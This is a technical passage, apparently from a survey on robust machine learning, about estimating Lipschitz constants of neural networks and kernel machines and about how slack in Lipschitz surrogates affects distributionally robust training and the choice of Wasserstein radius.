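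The product can also fall below the true constant if the layer norms are underestimated. Power iteration estimates each norm by repeatedly applying the weight matrix and its transpose to a random vector, which gradually lines up with the direction the matrix stretches most. Each round takes two multiplications by the weights, and the method also works for convolutional layers, so it scales to very large networks. But if it stops early, the vector still points partly in a less-stretched direction, and the estimate is too low. For $\mathrm{diag}(1, 0.9)$, starting from an equal mix of the two coordinates, one round gives 0.957 and ten rounds give 0.998. Ten such layers in a row have a true constant of 1, but the product of the one-round estimates is 0.64.

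The bound also depends on the Lipschitz constants of the activation functions. Luo and colleagues show that the constant is 1/4 for the sigmoid and 1/2 for softmax, while earlier papers used 1 for both. With ten layers of sigmoids, using 1 instead of 1/4 inflates the product by a factor of $4^{10}$, or about a million. GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, has a maximum slope of about 1.13. Using 1 for twelve GELU layers makes the product 4.3 times too small, so it may no longer be an upper bound.

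### Tighter upper bounds

Semidefinite programs take account of how the layers interact. These are convex optimisation problems in which a matrix that depends on the variables must have no positive eigenvalues. The best-known version for networks is LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019. It uses the fact that the slope of a ReLU is always between 0 and 1. If a unit's input changes by $u$ and its output by $v$, then $v(u - v) \ge 0$. The program looks for non-negative weights on these inequalities, one per unit, that together prove

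$$\|f(x) - f(x')\|^2 \le t\,\|x - x'\|^2$$

for the smallest possible $t$. The bound on the constant is $\sqrt t$.

In the test case, let both units' inputs change by $u = 10(x - x')$ and their outputs by $v_1$ and $v_2$. Adding twice the two inequalities to the squared change in the output gives

$$(v_1 - v_2)^2 + 2v_1(u - v_1) + 2v_2(u - v_2) = 2u(v_1 + v_2) - (v_1 + v_2)^2 \le u^2.$$

The added terms are never negative, so the output changes by at most $|u| = 10|x - x'|$, and the bound is exactly 10. The program does not use the thresholds at which the units switch on, so it would still give 10 if both units switched on at 1, even though the output would then always be zero. The matrix has a row for every input and every hidden unit, so 100,000 units give it ten billion entries.

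Compositional methods reduce computation by bounding small sections of a network separately and combining the results. For a residual block, which adds its input to the output of a branch $\phi$, the Lipschitz constant is at most $1 + \mathrm{Lip}(\phi)$. This bound can be far too high if the branch partly cancels the input. For example, a block whose branch computes $-x/2$ outputs $x/2$, so its constant is 0.5, but the bound is 1.5. Multiplying the bounds for ten such blocks in sequence gives a result $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ times too high.

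Luo and colleagues prove that the Lipschitz constant of a network with arbitrary skip connections is at most the sum, over all paths from input to output, of the product of the constants along each path. Where every path passes through a single point, they instead multiply the bounds for the sections on either side, and they describe the result as significantly tighter. But the sum over paths factors into the same product at such a point, so the two bounds are equal unless a section has a better bound from another method, such as a more computationally demanding semidefinite program. Multiplying the section bounds still ignores any cancellation between sections.

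Exact methods search the on-off patterns of the ReLUs. Jordan and Dimakis's LipMIP gives each ReLU a 0-or-1 variable and uses an integer-programming solver to search the patterns. For almost all ReLU networks, it finds the exact constant when distance is the sum of the absolute changes or the largest single change. The solver can rule out many patterns at once, but in the worst case its running time grows exponentially with the number of units, so the method suits only small networks. Stopping the solver early still gives a valid upper bound.

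Fast-Lip is a related method that takes less computation and covers only a ball around one input. It first determines which units stay on throughout the ball, which stay off and which may switch. For each input coordinate, it then adds up the contributions of the units that stay on and takes the worst case for those that may switch. In the test case, both units stay off within 0.5 of the data, so the local constant is 0, which shows that the adversarial risk at radius 0.5 is 0. This local constant does not bound the worst-case risk at order 1, which the previous section put at 0.455, because the opponent can move part of the mass beyond the ball. The surrogate for a finite order requires a constant that holds wherever the mass can go.

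### Sampled gradients

The length of the gradient at any point where the loss is smooth is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. Computing it takes only one backward pass, the same operation that training uses, so the method scales to networks of any size. But the largest gradient in a sample is an upper bound only if the sample includes the steepest point. In the test case, the gradient is 0 at the training data, so an estimate from those points misses the cliff.

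| Method | Estimate in the test case (true value 10) | Possible error | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer product, exact norms | 20 | high | a few multiplications per layer |
| Semidefinite program | 10 | high | a matrix with a row for each unit |
| Exact search over patterns | 10 | none for almost all networks | exponential in the worst case |
| Gradients at the data | 0 | low | one backward pass per point |

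Sampling away from the data helps when there are few features. If inputs range from 0 to 2, the steep stretch covers 5% of the range, and the chance that 100 random points all miss it is only 0.6%. With ten features, a steep region that covers 5% of the range of each fills about one part in $10^{13}$ of the space. Climbing towards steeper points from several random starts finds larger gradients than sampling alone, but it may stop at a local peak.

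CLEVER, a 2018 method by Weng and colleagues, is designed to correct for the steepest points missing from the sample. It records the largest gradient in each of many batches of points near an input, fits a distribution with a finite upper end to these maxima, and uses that upper end as the estimate. The estimate can be too high or too low. Statistical theory gives the distribution's form for very large batches, but a fit to finite batches does not guarantee an upper bound.

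Automatic differentiation can also give the wrong slope where a ReLU switches. The function $\max(0, x) - \max(0, -x)$ equals $x$, so its slope is 1 everywhere. At $x = 0$ both units switch, and software has to assign each ReLU a slope there. Assigning 0 gives a calculated slope of 0 for the function, and assigning 1 gives 2. LipMIP allows for every slope between 0 and 1 at a switching point, so the range it covers includes the true slope, but it would also give 2 for this function. It is exact for networks in general position, a condition that almost all networks meet and that rules out coincidences such as these two units switching at the same point.

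Measuring an inflation factor requires the true Lipschitz constant, which is available only for small networks or special cases. For larger networks, dividing a proved upper bound by the largest gradient found gives an upper limit on the inflation factor.

### Self-attention

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, process a sequence of vectors called tokens. In a self-attention layer, each token's output is a weighted average over the whole sequence. A softmax turns the dot products between that token and the others into the weights, which are positive and add up to 1. Changing a token therefore changes the weights, and the effect is greater when the tokens have large norms.

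Three tokens that are single numbers, $0$, $a$ and $-a$, are enough to show the problem. Let all the layer's weight matrices be 1. The first token's dot products are all zero, so it gives each token a weight of 1/3. If it moves from 0 to a small number $\epsilon$, the dot products with $a$ and $-a$ become $\epsilon a$ and $-\epsilon a$, which shifts weight from $-a$ to $a$. The output then changes at a rate of

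$$\frac{1 + 2a^2}{3}.$$

This is 1 for $a = 1$, 67 for $a = 10$ and 6,667 for $a = 100$. No finite constant covers all inputs, as Kim and colleagues proved for dot-product attention in 2021. If the inputs are unrestricted, the surrogate for a loss built on such a layer can be infinite.

Researchers have since derived bounds for inputs of limited size, and Luo and colleagues compare several of them. A 2024 bound by Hu and colleagues grows with the square of the sequence length, while one by Castin and colleagues from the same year grows only with its square root. A 2025 bound by Yudin and colleagues uses the attention weights at a given input and the softmax's sensitivity there. For the three tokens with $a = 10$, the bound by Hu and colleagues is 4,800 and the one by Yudin and colleagues is 134. The true slope is 67, so the inflation factors are about 72 and 2. The tighter bound holds only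 at that input. Assuming the least favourable attention weights gives a looser bound of about 202, which holds for every input whose squared length is at most 200.

In many transformers, layer normalisation limits the length of each token before it reaches the attention layer, so the layer's inputs stay in a bounded region. However, the normalisation step can have a large constant, and the bounds for successive blocks still multiply. *Tight Robustness Certificates and Wasserstein Distributional Attacks for Deep Neural Networks* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) combines bounds on attention with the rules for residual connections to get a bound that grows as $n^{H/2}$ for a transformer with $H$ blocks and $n$ tokens. With 100 tokens and 12 blocks, this factor alone is $10^{12}$, which is too large for a useful penalty at any ordinary radius. *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks* (Delattre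 and Cao, 2025) lists the "Lipschitzness gap in transformers" as an open problem. Another option is to replace dot-product attention with a layer designed to have a known constant.

### Kernel machines

Sampled gradients can give a guarantee for kernel machines. These models predict with a weighted sum of similarities between a new input and the training points:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{l}\sum_{a=1}^{l} \gamma_a\, k(x_a, x).$$

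The sums of Gaussian bumps in the previous section have this form. Only the weights $\gamma_a$ change in training, and the gradient at any fixed location is linear in them, so requiring it to have length at most $L$ is a convex constraint on the weights. A modeller could impose this constraint at many random locations, but Cranko and colleagues show that the number needed to control the gradient everywhere to within $\epsilon$ may grow as $1/\epsilon^d$ for $d$ features, which is far too many for images.

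They get around this by bounding all the gradients at once. Each partial derivative $g_j$ of $f$ is a function in the kernel's own function space, where evaluating it at $x$ means taking its inner product with $k(x, \cdot)$, a vector of length 1. Replacing that vector with the least favourable vector of length 1 can only raise the result, so

$$\sup_x \|\nabla f(x)\|_2^2 \le \lambda_{\max}(M), \qquad M_{ij} = \langle g_i, g_j \rangle,$$

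where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue. For a single Gaussian bump of height 1 and width 1, the bound on the slope is 1, while the steepest slope is 0.61, an inflation factor of 1.65.

The matrix $M$ has no convenient formula in general. For kernels that are products over the coordinates, such as the Gaussian, the off-diagonal entries can be calculated exactly. The diagonal entries need approximation in only one coordinate at a time, and Cranko and colleagues do this by sampling random values of that coordinate. They prove that if the largest eigenvalue of the estimated matrix is at most $L^2$, then that of the true matrix is at most $L^2 + \epsilon$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$. The number of samples required grows as $1/\epsilon^2$ but only with the logarithm of $d$, apart from factors that depend on the kernel. If $L = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.21$, for example, the true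 constant is at most 1.1 with high probability, so the surrogate remains valid with high probability if it uses 1.1.

Cranko and colleagues compared the eigenvalue bound with an older one based on the overall size of $f$ in the kernel's function space. On 100 random functions, the eigenvalue bound was significantly lower for both a Gaussian kernel and a five-layer "inverse" kernel. The sampling theorem shows that a moderate number of samples is enough for Gaussian and periodic kernels, but whether this holds for the inverse kernel is an open question. To speed up training, they started from 15 random locations and repeatedly added the steepest point that a hill-climbing search could find. This needed about a tenth as many samples, but the theorem does not cover this method. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, their kernel machine took 512 features from a trained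 residual network as its input. The constant therefore limits the effect of changes in those features, and a bound for changes in the pixels would also need the residual network's constant.

### Bracketing the worst-case risk

Le and colleagues bound the worst-case risk from both sides for ReLU classifiers. The network gives each class a score, or logit, and the loss is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class. For each on-off pattern $D$, let $J_D$ be the matrix of slopes of the logits. With Euclidean distances, the loss has a Lipschitz constant of at most

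$$L = \sqrt2\, \max_D \|J_D\|,$$

because moving the logits by one unit changes the cross-entropy by at most $\sqrt2$. For the lower bound, they look for patterns whose regions extend to infinity. In such a region, an opponent can move a tiny share of the mass as far as desired while a wrong class gains on the correct one at a constant rate. If $l$ is the highest such rate, then at order 1

$$\hat R(\theta) + l\,r \le R_r(\theta) \le \hat R(\theta) + L\,r.$$

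The width of this bracket depends on where the network is steepest. Suppose a wrong class's lead over the correct one equals $\max(0, 10(x-1))$, split evenly between the two logits. The steep region extends to infinity, so $l = L = 10$ and the surrogate is exact. If the lead is the cliff function from the test case, only the flat regions extend to infinity, so $l = 0$ while $L$ is still 10, and the bracket is as wide as the whole penalty. Pixel values are bounded, so no region extends to infinity for images and the lower bound no longer holds.

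Le and colleagues show that the two bounds meet on a classifier with two inputs, two classes and eight hidden units. For a deep network, computing $L$ means finding the steepest pattern, which is again NP-hard. Le and colleagues also state a similar lower bound for networks with smooth activations, but it cannot hold in general. If the logits come from tanh units, the logits and the loss are bounded, so the worst-case risk is bounded too, while the stated lower bound keeps growing with the radius.

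On large networks, the lower bound on the worst-case error rate comes from an attack. Every distribution the attack builds lies in the Wasserstein ball, so the error rate on it can't exceed the worst case. The basic version leaves part of each image's mass in place and moves the rest further than the radius. At order 1, half the mass can move a distance of $2r$. A stronger version, WDA++, estimates how far each image must move before the network misclassifies it, then allocates the shared budget first to the images that need to move least. If an image needs more than its allotted budget, only a fraction of its mass moves.

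The table gives the lowest accuracy that any of the attacks reached for three networks trained to resist adversarial examples. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs. The radius is the largest change in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Network, data and radius | No attack | Order $\infty$ | Order 2 | Order 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.7% | 73.5% | 46.5% | 32.9% |
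| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 84.6% | 55.5% | 27.4% | 15.2% |
| Swin-L, ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.6% | 58.0% | 31.0% | 18.0% |

For the first network, the worst-case error rate at order 1 is therefore between 67.1% and 100%. A Lipschitz certificate could lower the upper bound only if the estimated constant is small. For a loss that runs from 0 to 1 and equals 1 on every misclassified image, the average loss without an attack is at least 0.063, because the network misclassifies 6.3% of the images. With a radius of 0.031, the surrogate then exceeds 1 unless the estimated constant is below 30.

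## How slack in the bound changes the model that training selects

For a loss that never exceeds 1, a surrogate value above 1 is useless as a certificate. The surrogate may still be a good training objective, because training uses it only to compare models. Adding 100 to the surrogate of every model would make every certificate useless but leave the chosen model unchanged. Slack therefore affects which model training selects only through how it varies from model to model.

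### The excess-risk inequality

Write $S(\theta)$ for the surrogate and $s(\theta) = S(\theta) - R_r(\theta)$ for its slack. Let $\hat\theta$ be the model with the lowest surrogate and $\theta^*$ the robust optimum, the model with the lowest worst-case risk. By the choice of $\hat\theta$, we have $S(\hat\theta) \le S(\theta^*)$. Splitting each side into worst-case risk and slack gives

$$R_r(\hat\theta) + s(\hat\theta) \le R_r(\theta^*) + s(\theta^*),$$

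and therefore

$$R_r(\hat\theta) - R_r(\theta^*) \le s(\theta^*) - s(\hat\theta).$$

The left-hand side is the excess worst-case risk that results from training on the surrogate instead of on the worst-case risk itself. If the slack is the same for every model, the right-hand side is zero and training finds a robust optimum, however large the slack is. Extra slack on models with high worst-case risk is also harmless, since it only makes training less likely to select them. Slack is harmful when it is large for models with low worst-case risk and small for the alternatives.

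*Minimax statistical learning with Wasserstein distances* (Lee and Raginsky, 2017) compares two models on data that lie between 0 and 2, with all the training points below 1. The first model has a loss of 1 everywhere. The second has a loss of 0 below 1 and a large loss, say 10, from 1 upwards. Ordinary training always selects the second model, but robust training rejects it once the radius is large enough.

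The Lipschitz surrogate rules out the second model at every positive radius, because the jump makes that model's Lipschitz constant infinite. Suppose there are ten training points, the highest at 0.9, and the radius is 0.005 at order 1. The opponent can then move at most 5% of the mass to 1, so the worst-case risk is 0.5 for the second model, compared with 1 for the first. The second model is the robust optimum, but training with the surrogate selects the first.

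The argument also works with any other model $\theta'$ in place of $\theta^*$:

$$R_r(\hat\theta) - R_r(\theta^*) \le \big[R_r(\theta') - R_r(\theta^*)\big] + s(\theta') - s(\hat\theta).$$

For training, it is therefore enough that the slack is small at one nearly optimal model or, more generally, that such a model has little more slack than the one we choose. Certifying the chosen model instead requires the slack to be small at that model.

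Even if we know nothing else about the slack, it is at most the whole penalty, so the excess is at most $r\,\mathrm{Lip}(\theta^*)$. By the same reasoning, the excess from ordinary training is at most $r$ times the Lipschitz constant of the model with the lowest sample average. Lee and Raginsky state a version of this for the true distribution, with a further term for sampling error. The model with the lowest sample average often has a much larger Lipschitz constant than the robust optimum, which makes the limit for ordinary training much larger.

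If the objective is within $\delta$ of the worst-case risk for every model, the excess is at most $2\delta$, even if the objective is not an upper bound. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2020) prove a result of this kind for the small-radius slope formula in *Principled Learning Method for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization with Local Perturbations*, assuming bounded data and an order above 2. When the gradient of the loss is Lipschitz, the approximation adds a term to the excess that shrinks like $r^2$, up to a factor of $\log n$.

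### Two data points and an inflated constant

Take two training points, $x = m$ with label 1 and $x = -m$ with label $-1$. The model is linear with score $wx$, the loss is logistic and the labels are fixed. Both points then have the loss $\log(1 + e^{-wm})$, and the Lipschitz constant is $|w|$. If we overestimate the constant by a factor $k$, the surrogate is

$$\log(1 + e^{-wm}) + rk|w|.$$

For positive $w$, the derivative is $-m/(1 + e^{wm}) + rk$. Setting it to zero gives

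$$w = \frac{1}{m}\ln\Big(\frac{m}{rk} - 1\Big).$$

This is positive only if $rk < m/2$. In that case, the model at the minimum gives the correct label a probability of $1 - rk/m$, which falls linearly as $k$ increases. When $rk \ge m/2$, the minimum is at $w = 0$, where the model gives both labels a probability of one half at every input. We call this a collapse to a constant predictor.

The table uses $m = 1$ and $r = 0.1$. Its last column is the true worst-case risk at order 1, which equals the surrogate with $k = 1$ because the loss is convex.

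| Inflation factor $k$ | Weight $w$ | Probability of the correct label | Average loss | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.20 | 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.325 |
| 2 | 1.39 | 0.8 | 0.223 | 0.362 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.6 | 0.511 | 0.551 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

Doubling the constant raises worst-case risk by only 0.037, but multiplying it by 5 adds 0.368. With $k = 4$, the slack is $0.3w$, which is 0.659 at the robust optimum and 0.122 at the chosen model. The difference of 0.537 is the most excess risk the inequality allows, and it is more than twice the actual excess of 0.226.

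Inflation by a factor of $k$ has the same effect as multiplying the radius $r$ by $k$, since the two appear only as a product. The model selected with $k = 4$ at radius 0.1 is therefore the exact robust optimum for radius 0.4. It protects against a larger shift than we specified, so it fits the data less well.

Training can collapse to a constant predictor even when the bound has no slack. With $k = 1$ and a radius of 0.5 or more, the constant predictor has the lowest worst-case risk at order 1, so a better estimate of the Lipschitz constant would not change the result. If that predictor seems too cautious, the remedy is a smaller radius or a different ball.

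The choice of order also matters. At order $\infty$ and radius 0.1, the worst-case risk is $\log(1 + e^{-0.9w})$, which approaches zero as $w$ grows. Minimising the surrogate still gives $w = 2.20$, where this risk is 0.13. For large $w$ the slack is about $0.1w$, so it is largest for the models with the lowest worst-case risk.

### Confidence before accuracy

Every positive $w$ puts the decision boundary at 0 and classifies both points correctly, even at $k = 4.9$, where the model gives the correct class a probability barely above 1/2. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Pay attention to your loss* that something similar holds for any classifier, because dividing all of a network's scores by its Lipschitz constant reduces the constant to 1 and leaves every predicted class unchanged. A heavier penalty can therefore lead training to shrink the scores, which lowers confidence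 but not accuracy.

Accuracy is more sensitive to the bound on real data. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) trained networks on CIFAR-10 under fixed limits on the Lipschitz constant. Lowering the limit from 32 to 16 reduced accuracy by about 1 point and average confidence by 6 points, from 88% to 82%. At a limit of 1, accuracy was 63% and confidence was 40%. Confidence fell first and further, but accuracy also began to fall long before a collapse.

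One reason is that a low limit changes which patterns are worth fitting. In an example by Béthune and colleagues, each class has 90% of its points in a large cluster and 10% in a small one. Under a low limit, the classifier with the lowest loss ignores the small clusters. Separating them would require a steep slope, and the few points involved do not reduce the average loss enough to justify it.

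We can also say when a collapse becomes unavoidable for a classifier of any kind. The logistic loss lies on or above its tangent at a score of zero, so it is at least $\log 2 - ys/2$ for a score $s$ and label $y$. Suppose the two classes are equally common, and let $W$ be the order-1 Wasserstein distance between them. By the Kantorovich-Rubinstein theorem, the mean scores of the two classes differ by at most $W\,\mathrm{Lip}(f)$, so

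$$\hat R(f) + rk\,\mathrm{Lip}(f) \ge \log 2 + \Big(rk - \frac{W}{4}\Big)\mathrm{Lip}(f).$$

Once $rk$ reaches $W/4$, no model has a lower surrogate than the constant predictor. In the two-point example, $W = 2m$, so the threshold is again $m/2$.

Just below the threshold, the best flexible model is close to the one that maximises the difference between the mean scores for a given Lipschitz constant. Béthune and colleagues prove that such a model can have an error rate close to one half for some pairs of classes that do not overlap. The two-point example therefore overstates accuracy near the collapse.

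### When retuning the weight helps

Most users choose the penalty weight by cross-validation rather than from a known radius. They try several weights and keep the one whose models do best on parts of the data left out of training. If the estimate is too high by the same factor $k$ for every model, cross-validation can undo the error completely, because a weight of $r/k$ gives the correct penalty. In the two-point example with $k = 4$, a weight of 0.025 gives $w = 2.20$ again.

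The same inflated estimate is worthless as a certificate. At $w = 2.20$ and radius 0.1 it gives a bound of 0.984, which is worse than the 0.693 that the constant predictor guarantees without any training. Some very large errors are harmless to training, such as the millionfold inflation from using the wrong constant for ten sigmoid layers, because the factor is the same for every network of that design.

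Retuning can fail when the factor differs between models. Suppose there are three candidate models, the radius is 0.1, and the surrogate would be exact with the true Lipschitz constants.

| Model | Sample average | True constant | Estimated constant | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 5 | 5 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.20 | 1 | 10 | 0.30 |
| Constant | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |

Model B is the robust optimum, but training never selects it. With a penalty weight of $c$, the surrogate is $0.10 + 5c$ for model A and $0.20 + 10c$ for model B, so it is lower for A than for B at every weight. Training selects A until $c$ reaches about 0.12 and the constant predictor after that. Layer products can cause this problem because their inflation factor depends on how the weights of neighbouring layers align.

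If the errors were reversed, with estimates of 50 for A and 1 for B, training at $c = 0.1$ would select B. An inflation factor that varies between models does harm only when it changes the order of the top-ranked models.

### Surrogate minimisers against exact ones

The most direct test of this reasoning uses linear models with discrete features, such as the day of the week or the presence of a symptom. *It's All in the Mix* (Belbasi, Selvi and Wiesemann, 2023) gives a practical way to minimise the exact worst-case risk at order 1 when these features can take only their permitted values. The paper compares this method with the usual shortcut of letting the features take any real value. If the labels are fixed, the shortcut is the Lipschitz surrogate.

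The shortcut's worst case includes impossible data. In one of the paper's examples, the only feature is $-1$ or 1 and agrees with the label 80% of the time. At a radius of 0.85, the worst distribution for the shortcut puts about 6% of its mass on feature values between 1.5 and 7.5 in magnitude. The model's exact worst-case risk here never exceeds 2, but the shortcut's value grows without limit as the radius increases.

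The slack also varies between models because it depends on which features have large weights and on the values those features already have in the sample. Belbasi and colleagues prove that, when the data mix continuous and discrete features and the radius is large enough, no penalty that depends only on the model's weights reproduces the exact worst-case risk. Retuning the Lipschitz penalty therefore can't make the two objectives equal, although they might still select similar models.

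Belbasi and colleagues ran simulations with 20 data points and 20 binary features, varying how many features the method treated as binary and choosing the radius by cross-validation. For all six loss functions they tried, the average loss on new data tended to fall as the method treated more features as binary, so retuning the radius did not fully compensate for the slack in the bound.

On eight standard classification data sets, the difference was usually small. The table gives the percentage of errors on held-out data for models with the logistic loss.

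| Data | Ordinary training | Shortcut | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight data sets | 15.0 | 14.8 | 14.2 |
| Lymphography | 17.2 | 17.4 | 14.7 |
| Lymphography, half the data | 24.0 | 19.1 | 17.7 |
| Heart scans (SPECT) | 20.3 | 17.9 | 18.4 |
| Heart scans (SPECT), half the data | 23.2 | 19.7 | 19.4 |

The exact method made fewer errors in 11 of the 16 comparisons, the same number in 3 and more in 2, with the full and half-size versions of the data counted separately. Its advantage tended to be larger when there were many discrete features. On half the lymphography data, the shortcut achieved over three quarters of the exact method's improvement over ordinary training, but on the full data it achieved none of it.

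These experiments measure errors on new data from the same source, not the worst-case risk in the inequality. The radius grid for the standard data sets had only four values (0, 0.00001, 0.001 and 0.1), so a finer search might have narrowed the gap. The results still fit the theory, because a loose surrogate often selects a model about as good as the one the exact risk selects, and it does worse where the slack depends strongly on the model.

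### Neural networks that keep the slack small

The excess worst-case risk is never negative, so the inequality also implies that $s(\hat\theta) \le s(\theta^*)$, meaning the chosen model has no more slack than the robust optimum. Training on an upper bound thus favours models for which the bound is tight, so measurements on ordinarily trained networks can make the bound look looser than it is for networks trained on it.

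Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) observed this in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, using a training method based on layer products. They gave the network an extra output that scores highest whenever the Lipschitz bound is too large to prove that the predicted class is stable within the radius. Training penalises that output as a wrong answer. To check the bound, they searched for the steepest slopes they could find in the trained networks. These reached 83% of the bound on MNIST, 70% on CIFAR-10 and 47% on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, so the inflation factors were at most about 1.2, 1.4 and 2.1. The bounds for networks trained without this method were several orders of magnitude larger.

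On CIFAR-10, Leino and colleagues' network classified 58% of test images correctly with a proof of stability, compared with 51% for an earlier method that trains with tighter bounds computed around each image. Part of the gain came from a different activation function, but they report that their method also matched or beat the earlier methods with ReLUs.

Leino and colleagues also prove that using a single Lipschitz constant for the whole space need not limit which points can be certified. If a classifier's local constants are small enough to certify a finite set of points, another classifier makes the same predictions on those points and certifies them all with its global constant. Its score is proportional to the distance from a boundary drawn midway between points with different labels, so it is equally steep everywhere. This classifier is the good model with little slack that the more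 general inequality requires, but they caution that training may not find it.

The inequality assumes that training reaches the minimum of the surrogate. If training stops $\eta$ above that minimum, the limit on the excess rises by $\eta$. A tighter bound may be so much harder to minimise that the result is worse. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, studied this with convex relaxations, which certify a network by enclosing the possible outputs of each unit in a simpler shape. The loosest method, IBP, tracks a separate interval for each unit. After training with IBP on MNIST, they could certify 86.8% of images against changes of up to 0.3 in every pixel. A provably tighter method, hBox, reached 83.7%, and CROWN, which is tighter still in practice, reached 70.2%.

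Jovanović and colleagues show that a provably tighter relaxation could never do worse with a perfect optimiser, so when one does worse in practice, the cause must be the optimisation. They find that the tighter methods produce losses that jump as the weights change or depend on the weights in complicated ways, which hinders gradient-based training. These relaxations bound the effect of separate changes to each image and are not Lipschitz surrogates, but the same trade-off can arise with any bound that is hard to optimise.

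The training objective often differs from the certificate. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) notes that leading methods deliberately make the IBP intervals too narrow to be valid bounds, because this weakens the regularisation and improves the trained network. Leino and colleagues run only a few rounds of power iteration at each training step, so their estimate may be slightly too low. They compute a valid bound once, after training.

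## Choosing the radius and the distance

The penalty weight in the Lipschitz surrogate is the radius $r$, so it is measured in the same units as the data. At order 1, setting $r = 0.1$ guards against every change that moves the data by at most 0.1 on average. Overestimating the Lipschitz constant has the same effect as increasing the radius, so this interpretation holds only if the estimate is reasonably accurate.

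The right radius depends on why the training sample differs from the target distribution. An and Gao (2021), in *Generalization Bounds for (Wasserstein) Robust Optimization*, separate sampling error from a change in the environment. Sampling error falls as the sample grows, so a radius that covers it can shrink. Collecting more old cases does not reduce a change in the environment, such as a new scanner or a different group of patients, so a radius that covers it has to stay fixed.

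### A ball that contains the true distribution

The oldest recipe for sampling error makes the ball large enough to contain the true distribution with high probability. For $n$ training points with $d$ features and a label, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues give the order-1 radius

$$r_n = \Big(\frac{\log(c_1/\eta)}{c_2\, n}\Big)^{1/(d+1)}$$

for large samples and at least two features. Here $\eta$ is the accepted chance of failure, and the constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the dimension and on how quickly the tails of the distribution decay. The data must have light tails, as bounded or normally distributed data do.

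The exponent comes from how far mass has to travel to turn a continuous distribution into the sample. Every unit of mass has to reach some training point. Balls of radius $s$ around the $n$ points cover a volume proportional to $n s^{d+1}$, so most of the mass has to travel about $n^{-1/(d+1)}$. No better rate is possible for distributions in general. The table leaves out the constants.

| Training points | Containing ball, 10 features | Containing ball, 784 features | $n^{-1/2}$ |
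|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.28 | 0.98 | 0.001 |

With 10,000 points and ten features, the radius of the containing ball is 43 times what it would be if it shrank like $n^{-1/2}$. Halving the radius takes $2^{11} = 2{,}048$ times as much data, compared with 4 times at the faster rate, and a radius of 0.01 would take $10^{22}$ points. For images, which have many more features, the radius hardly shrinks as data is added.

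In return, the guarantee covers every model at once, however complex the models are and however training chose among them.

### Why a smaller radius is enough

The worst-case risk can be an upper bound on the true loss even if the ball does not contain the true distribution. By the Kantorovich-Rubinstein theorem, an order-1 ball contains the true distribution only if the sample gives accurate averages for all functions with slope at most 1, but training uses a much smaller family of functions.

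Let $\sigma$ be the root mean square distance of a data point from the mean of the data. For a single model fixed in advance, the standard deviation of the loss is at most $\sigma\,\mathrm{Lip}(\theta)$, so the standard error of the sample average is at most $\sigma\,\mathrm{Lip}(\theta)/\sqrt n$. A radius of $2\sigma/\sqrt n$ therefore makes the penalty at least two standard errors, in any dimension. Choosing a radius that covers all candidate models at once is harder, because training uses the same sample to choose among them.

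Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues show that, for linear models with a Lipschitz loss and a fixed number of features, a radius of order $\sqrt{(\log(1/\eta) + d \log n)/n}$ is enough. They assume light tails, features that can take any value, and weights whose size is bounded above and away from zero. The lower bound on the weights is restrictive for classification. It holds automatically in regression with movable labels, because the label adds a fixed entry of $-1$ to the weight vector.

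*Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning* (Blanchet, Kang and Murthy, 2016), the source of the order-2 formula for squared loss, bases the radius on the parameters instead of the loss. It uses the smallest radius for which, with say 95% probability, the ball contains at least one distribution under which the best parameters for the true distribution are also optimal. Suppose the model is a constant vector $\theta$ and the loss is $\|z - \theta\|_2^2$, so that the best $\theta$ for any distribution is its mean. The ball then only needs to contain a distribution with the true mean, and the nearest one is the sample with every point shifted by the error in the sample mean. With ten independent features of variance 1 and 10,000 points, that error is below 0.043 with 95% probability.

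In general, their radius shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ as the sample grows with the dimension held fixed. They assume independent data and a smooth condition, such as a zero average gradient, that identifies the best parameters. For the square-root lasso they also treat high dimensions and obtain the explicit weight

$$r = \frac{\pi}{\pi - 2}\cdot\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1 - \alpha/2d)}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the quantile function of the standard normal distribution and $1-\alpha$ is the confidence level. At 95% confidence with 10,000 points, this is 0.077 for ten features and only 0.112 for a thousand. On simulated and real data, the formula did about as well as cross-validation without the repeated fitting.

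These are mostly results for large samples. Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, proves one for finite samples that covers general losses. At orders 1 and 2, with a radius of about $1/\sqrt n$, the true loss of every candidate model exceeds its worst-case risk by at most a remainder of about $1/n$, up to logarithmic factors. The data must be independent, and the loss must have a finite Lipschitz constant at order 1 or a Lipschitz gradient at order 2. The family of losses must not be too complex. The true distribution $P$ must also satisfy a transport inequality, which limits how far it can move without a large change in its probabilities. At order 1 a typical version is

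$$W_1(Q, P)^2 \le \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) \quad \text{for every } Q,$$

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Any bounded distribution satisfies it for some $\tau$.

An and Gao extend the guarantees to losses with kinks and to dependent data such as the successive states of a Markov chain. One of their results applies directly to the Lipschitz surrogate. For independent data, with probability at least $1 - e^{-t}$, the true loss of every candidate model is at most its surrogate plus a term of order $1/n$, if

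$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\tau\,(t + \log M)}{n}}.$$

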